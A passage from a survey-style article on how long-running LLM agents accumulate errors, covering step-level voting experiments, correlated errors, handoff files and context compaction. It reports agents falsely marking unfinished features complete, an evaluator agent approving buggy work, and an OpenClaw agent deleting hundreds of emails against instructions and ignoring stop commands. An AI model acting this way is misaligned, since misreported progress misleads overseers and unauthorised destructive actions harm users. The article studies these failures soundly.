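The task suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained the full procedure, so the model never had to plan. The positions of the 20 disks fully described the state and fit on one line of text. Each step had only one right answer, so the program could count votes by checking for identical text. By contrast, an agent repairing a web shop has to discover what to do, and two correct edits to `invoice.py` may look different.

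Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested agents only on executing a solution, not on finding one. In a small extension, agents also voted on how to divide up multiplication problems. They solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, but these problems still have exact answers.

### Steps that a fresh instance gets wrong

With one-step contexts, an agent cannot recover from an error. If a wrong position wins the vote, every later call starts from it without the history that would reveal the mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows how this can matter in a task with fewer than 200 moves.

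They used a puzzle in which a player swaps n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty cell. As in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the prompt contained the procedure, and each call made one move. When a move needed a three-vote lead to be chosen, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13, where the solution takes 195 moves.

The errors were concentrated in a few steps. The model was almost always right on most moves, but at n = 12 and above it was wrong more than half the time on some of them. Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and all the wrong answers agree, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when a lead of three votes is required, and less than 2% of the time when a lead of ten is required.

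LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, restores a little context. It first samples several independent answers and accepts a move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts the next eight moves from the current position and also from the one before it. The program discards predictions that conflict with moves it has already accepted, then chooses the next move by vote. This raised o4-mini's success at n = 13 from zero to 76% and used nearly five times as many tokens.

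A few correct steps can make the next one easier. On GPT-5.2's hardest move at n = 15, the model was right 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. This is the opposite of self-conditioning, in which past errors make new ones more likely. The baseline therefore isn't always the lowest error rate an agent can reach, because a short, correct history may be better than none. On the harder puzzles, GPT-5.2 also did better when it made as many moves as it could before each restart than when it restarted after every move.

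LEAD accepts unanimous answers without looking ahead, so it misses an error that all the first answers share. This happened often enough with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that LEAD needed 70 answers per step instead of 17 to make unanimous wrong answers less likely.

### How far errors coincide

Separate calls to a model don't influence each other, but their errors can still coincide because the same steps are hard for the model each time. Suppose an agent is wrong 60% of the time on one step in a hundred and 0.1% of the time on the rest, for an average error rate of 0.7%. Two answers to the same step would both be wrong in 0.36% of cases, about 70 times as often as the 0.005% expected if every step had the average error rate.

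Meyerson and colleagues found a milder version of this in the million-step run. They expected the first two votes to both be wrong on only one or two steps if errors were independent. Before they rejected long or malformed answers, both votes were wrong on far more steps than that. Rejecting those answers reduced the number. An earlier check on 10,000 steps had found no step that two separate runs both got wrong. But at an error rate of about 0.1%, each run would have had only about ten errors, so this check could rule out only a strong overlap between the runs' errors.

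One step in the full run took 18 votes. In two of the wrong sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues publish for it, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. Both answers gave the same illegal move but different new positions, so the program counted them as different answers. If the positions had also matched, the program would have counted two votes for the same wrong answer.

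Claims about voting can be far too optimistic if they ignore shared errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lyzr that splits business tasks into small actions and gives each action to five model instances. The system groups similar answers and selects one from the largest group. If that group has less than 60% of the votes, the system adds more instances, up to 13. The paper claims that this reduces errors from 50,000 per million actions to 3.4.

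This figure appears to be calculated rather than measured. According to an appendix, the error rates come from a formula that assumes each instance independently errs 5% of the time. For 13 instances, though, that formula gives about 1.0 per million, not 3.4. The rule for adding instances wouldn't produce the improvement either, because three matching wrong answers out of five make up 60% of the votes, enough for the program to accept them without asking for more.

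Patel and colleagues also report how strongly errors were correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all instances fail together), but they don't explain how they measured this. The table shows what their formula for correlated errors gives for 13 instances that are each wrong 5% of the time.

| How the instances differ | Reported correlation | Errors per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, little random variation | 0.42 | 21,000 |
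| Same model, more random variation | 0.18 | 9,000 |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 4,000 |
| Fully independent errors | 0 | 1 |

Even with different model families, the error rate is more than a thousand times the claimed 3.4 errors per million. Patel and colleagues state that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99, but the equation behind this claim is inverted. To reach that rate with 13 instances, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005. They do acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the instances share.

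Using different models still seems worthwhile. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps in the checkers puzzle largely differed among o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and other models, so one model could often answer correctly where another fails. They suggest combining models but haven't tested it.

Ordinary code can also catch some errors that every instance makes. On the hardest checkers moves, o4-mini usually dropped a piece from a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 usually added one. A program that counts the pieces would reject these answers every time, which would probably leave the right answer in the majority, though Pushkin and Abbé consider it unclear whether rejecting suspicious answers would help with such systematic errors. The program for the Towers of Hanoi already had a check like this, which discarded any answer in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice.

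## Reports from developers and users of long-running agents

Few developers run a vote on every step. Most rely on summaries, handoff files and tests, and some have published accounts of the results. These accounts can show that a failure happens, or that a fix worked for one model on one kind of task. But developers seldom count their runs or repeat them without the fix, so it's usually unclear how often the failure happens or what caused it.

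### Agents that stopped too early

Anthropic reports in its post on long-running applications that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as the context approached the limit, even when much of the task remained. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Compaction didn't stop it, but resets with a structured handoff file did, so Anthropic came to depend on resets.

Stopping early is a different kind of error from the wrong sums and miscopied numbers in the step-level experiments. It seems to depend on how full the context is, so an agent could stop early even if its long history contained no errors. The success of resets against early stopping is therefore weak evidence that they also reduce ordinary mistakes.

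The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the old resets "dead weight" on the newer model. When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into sprints, in which the agent built one feature at a time. The agent then worked coherently for over two hours on a browser-based music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

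A reset schedule that one model needs can be useless for the next. Anthropic's developer removed one component at a time and inspected the result, but the post describes only a few runs and gives no error counts, so it doesn't show that compaction now keeps the error rate constant. One error it describes was in the music program, whose record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A separate testing agent had to point this out.

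Other developers still keep contexts short. One, writing on slhck.info (2026), won't give a whole project to one session, despite reporting that the newest models can keep going far longer than expected a year earlier.

### What a new session inherits

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes handoff files that carry more than a summary between sessions. The first session turns the user's request into a list of required features and sets up a progress log, a Git repository, and a script that starts the application and runs basic tests. The list often has more than 200 items, all initially marked as failing, because the first session builds no features. Later sessions read the progress log, run the tests and add features step by step.

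These files differ in how well they can expose an error from an earlier session:

| Carried state | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Feature list | A requirement that nobody has built yet, but not a feature that an earlier session wrongly marked as working |
| Progress log | Little, because the agent that made the error also wrote the log |
| Git history | What changed and when, but not which version is right |
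| Tests at the start of a session | Broken code or wrong results, if a test covers them |

In the web shop, a test that buys a $100 item and expects $20 of tax would expose the agent's mistake about tax rates before the next session built on it. A test that only checks whether the checkout page loads would pass despite the mistake.

The feature list keeps the user's requirements from being lost in a summary, as long as the agent doesn't overwrite it. AI Engineer (2026) recounts that Anthropic's team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text notes. The format can't prevent destructive edits, so the team also gave the agent firm rules. According to JR Academy, the agent may mark an item as passing but may not otherwise edit it or remove it.

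A wrong status is still dangerous, since later sessions have no reason to return to a feature already marked as finished. In practice, agents marked features as complete after narrow code tests had passed, although the features didn't work in the actual interface. Some later sessions saw the existing progress and declared the whole project finished. To address this, Anthropic had the agent try each feature in a real browser, as a user would, before changing its status.

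The 2026 design adds a planner agent and an evaluator agent. The planner expands the user's short request into a specification but leaves out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built from the specification. In the repair model's terms, leaving them out lowers the chance of corrupting the state.

Error correction comes from the evaluator, which clicks through the running application, checks the database and compares the results with criteria that it and the builder agreed on before any coding. One sprint, on a level editor for a video game, had 27 criteria. Because the evaluator examines the program itself as well as the builder's account of it, it can find errors that the handoff files repeat.

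But the evaluator is also a Claude model, and at first it was a poor tester. It found real bugs, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Anthropic's developer had to revise the evaluator's instructions over several rounds, and it still missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. A lenient evaluator adds almost nothing, so this tuning matters as much as having an evaluator.

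Anthropic compared the full design with a single agent on a request for a video game maker, using Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input, while the full design's game could be played. But the full design cost more than 20 times as much, and it had a planner and a much longer specification as well as the evaluator, so the better result can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

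### When products compact, and what they put back

Claude Code compacts automatically as the context nears its limit, and users can set an earlier threshold. According to Anthropic's documentation, it replaces the conversation with a structured summary, then reloads the project's main instruction file in full. It also reloads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, favoring the most recently modified, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. It summarizes rules tied to particular files along with everything else. An instruction that the user typed into the chat therefore lasts only if the summary restates it.

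Reloading files gives the agent some evidence that hasn't passed through the summary. In the web shop, however, the five reloaded files would be recently edited ones, so they wouldn't include `tax.py`, which the agent has read but never changed. They might include `invoice.py`, whose faulty division would seem to confirm that the rates are percentages.

Anthropic also offers compaction as a service for developers who build their own agents. Compaction starts at 150,000 tokens by default, and developers can't set the threshold below 50,000. As He explains, it condenses the entire transcript, including the user's messages and any earlier summaries. Developers can replace the summary instructions. They can also have the service pause after compaction, which would let their program add the user's original request again.

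Docker Agent, a program for running agents, compacts at 90% of the context window by default. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* recommends using a cheaper model to write the summaries, and in its example Claude Haiku 4.5 writes them for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is risky because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did much worse with Haiku's summaries in tests by Salle and colleagues. Users can read the latest summary word for word, which helps them notice a missing instruction before the agent violates it.

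By default, all three products trigger compaction based on token count, regardless of whether the agent has just finished a subtask. But search agents did better when they summarized just after finishing a subtask.

Some developers try to make compaction reversible. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps a complete log of each session outside the context, and the program can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. The blog Irrational Exuberance describes giving an agent its previous context as a virtual file after each compaction. It reports satisfactory results, but most of the workflows don't need a large context. Neither account includes figures on how often agents look at the old record, so it's unclear whether these designs avoid the problem that Salle and colleagues found, where saving the history brought no gain.

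Developers can also keep text out of the context from the start. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 improved from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, when it could write code to filter the results of its tool calls. Filtering leaves less text to summarize later, but it can also discard something the agent needs.

### Models that learn to summarize

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its model Composer to summarize its own work. Cassano and Rush describe the procedure in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. When the context reaches a fixed length, the program prompts Composer for a summary. Composer reasons about what to keep, then writes the summary and continues from it. The program adds the current plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

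In training, everything Composer writes during a run, including its summaries, receives the same reward, which depends on the final result. This makes it more likely to write summaries that lead to success and less likely to omit essential information. MemAgent's training is similar, except that Composer summarizes its own actions instead of someone else's document.

Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for those produced with a carefully written prompt. Cassano and Rush say training also halved the "error from compaction" on Cursor's own coding benchmark, with compaction thresholds of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. They don't define this error, but it is probably the drop in benchmark score that compaction causes. If so, half of the drop remained, and the figure doesn't measure errors per step.

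They also publish a summary from one successful run, in which Composer spent 170 turns adapting the game Doom to a simulated processor. The summary condenses more than 100,000 tokens. It is better than a list of achievements because it includes the remaining failures, suggestions for what to investigate next and a warning that one of the agent's changes may hide bugs. In a later context, the agent can use such warnings to find errors carried over from an earlier one.

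One line in the short summary, however, could be misread as saying that the program needed position-independent code, a compiler option, when the solution was to turn that option off. Two other lines list the setting that turns it off, so a careful reader can work out what was meant.

*CompactionRL* (2026) reports gains from training open models with compaction. GLM-4.5-Air improved by 7.0 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, to 66.8%, and by 3.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, to 24.5%. The developers then used the method to train the much larger GLM-5.2. These scores measure performance on whole tasks, so better summaries may account for only part of the gains.

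Anthropic has seen a similar improvement from one model to the next. On BrowseComp with compaction, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better choices about what to remember. But Sonnet 4.5 also tended to stop early, and an agent that stops early doesn't benefit from a larger budget. The newer models may also be better at searching.

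Notes that agents wrote while playing Pokémon show more directly what models keep. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had written 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten organized files, which included lessons from its failures, such as how to beat a particular opponent.

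One of these lessons is that a wall is "CONFIRMED SOLID" along its whole length. A correct note means the agent never has to test the wall again, but a mistake could keep it away from the correct route for thousands of steps. The agent recorded the step number, which would help it find the original evidence if the program had kept a log.

### A deleted inbox and a forgotten scene

The best-known report of an instruction lost in compaction comes from Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It removed hundreds of emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says the same workflow had gone well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction,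 and she believes the agent lost the instruction during that step.

This is plausible because in the controlled email experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents deleted emails far more often when the summary had dropped a similar instruction. But nobody has published OpenClaw's summary, so outsiders can't check whether it included the instruction.

Yue's screenshots show the agent continuing to delete emails while she told it "Do not do that" and then to stop. The earlier loss of an instruction can't explain why it didn't obey these later messages. Perhaps the program didn't pass them to the model until the model had finished its current work. Yue had also removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files beforehand, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she thought she might have missed some.

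When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This reply doesn't show that the instruction had survived, because Yue's question repeated it and the model could have given the same answer either way.

The agent then wrote the rule into its memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that Yue had given the original instruction only in the chat, while this file survives compaction. Saving the rule there prevents a bad summary from dropping it, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. A program that blocks deletions until the user approves them would work even if the model lost the rule or didn't follow it.

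A more recent case comes from a chat rather than an agent doing a job. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes an interactive thriller of more than 6,000 messages, which the app compacted at least six times. After a compaction in late September, Claude Opus 5.5 was missing several events from a few scenes earlier and guessed wrong about one of them.

After earlier compactions, the app had stored the full conversation in a file and given the model its location. This time the model couldn't retrieve the older text, and according to its output, it could access only a notice that the content was redacted. EshAlora attributes this to a flag from the app's safety filter, which is hard to confirm from outside. EshAlora then retold the missing events from memory, and the model added them to its notes.
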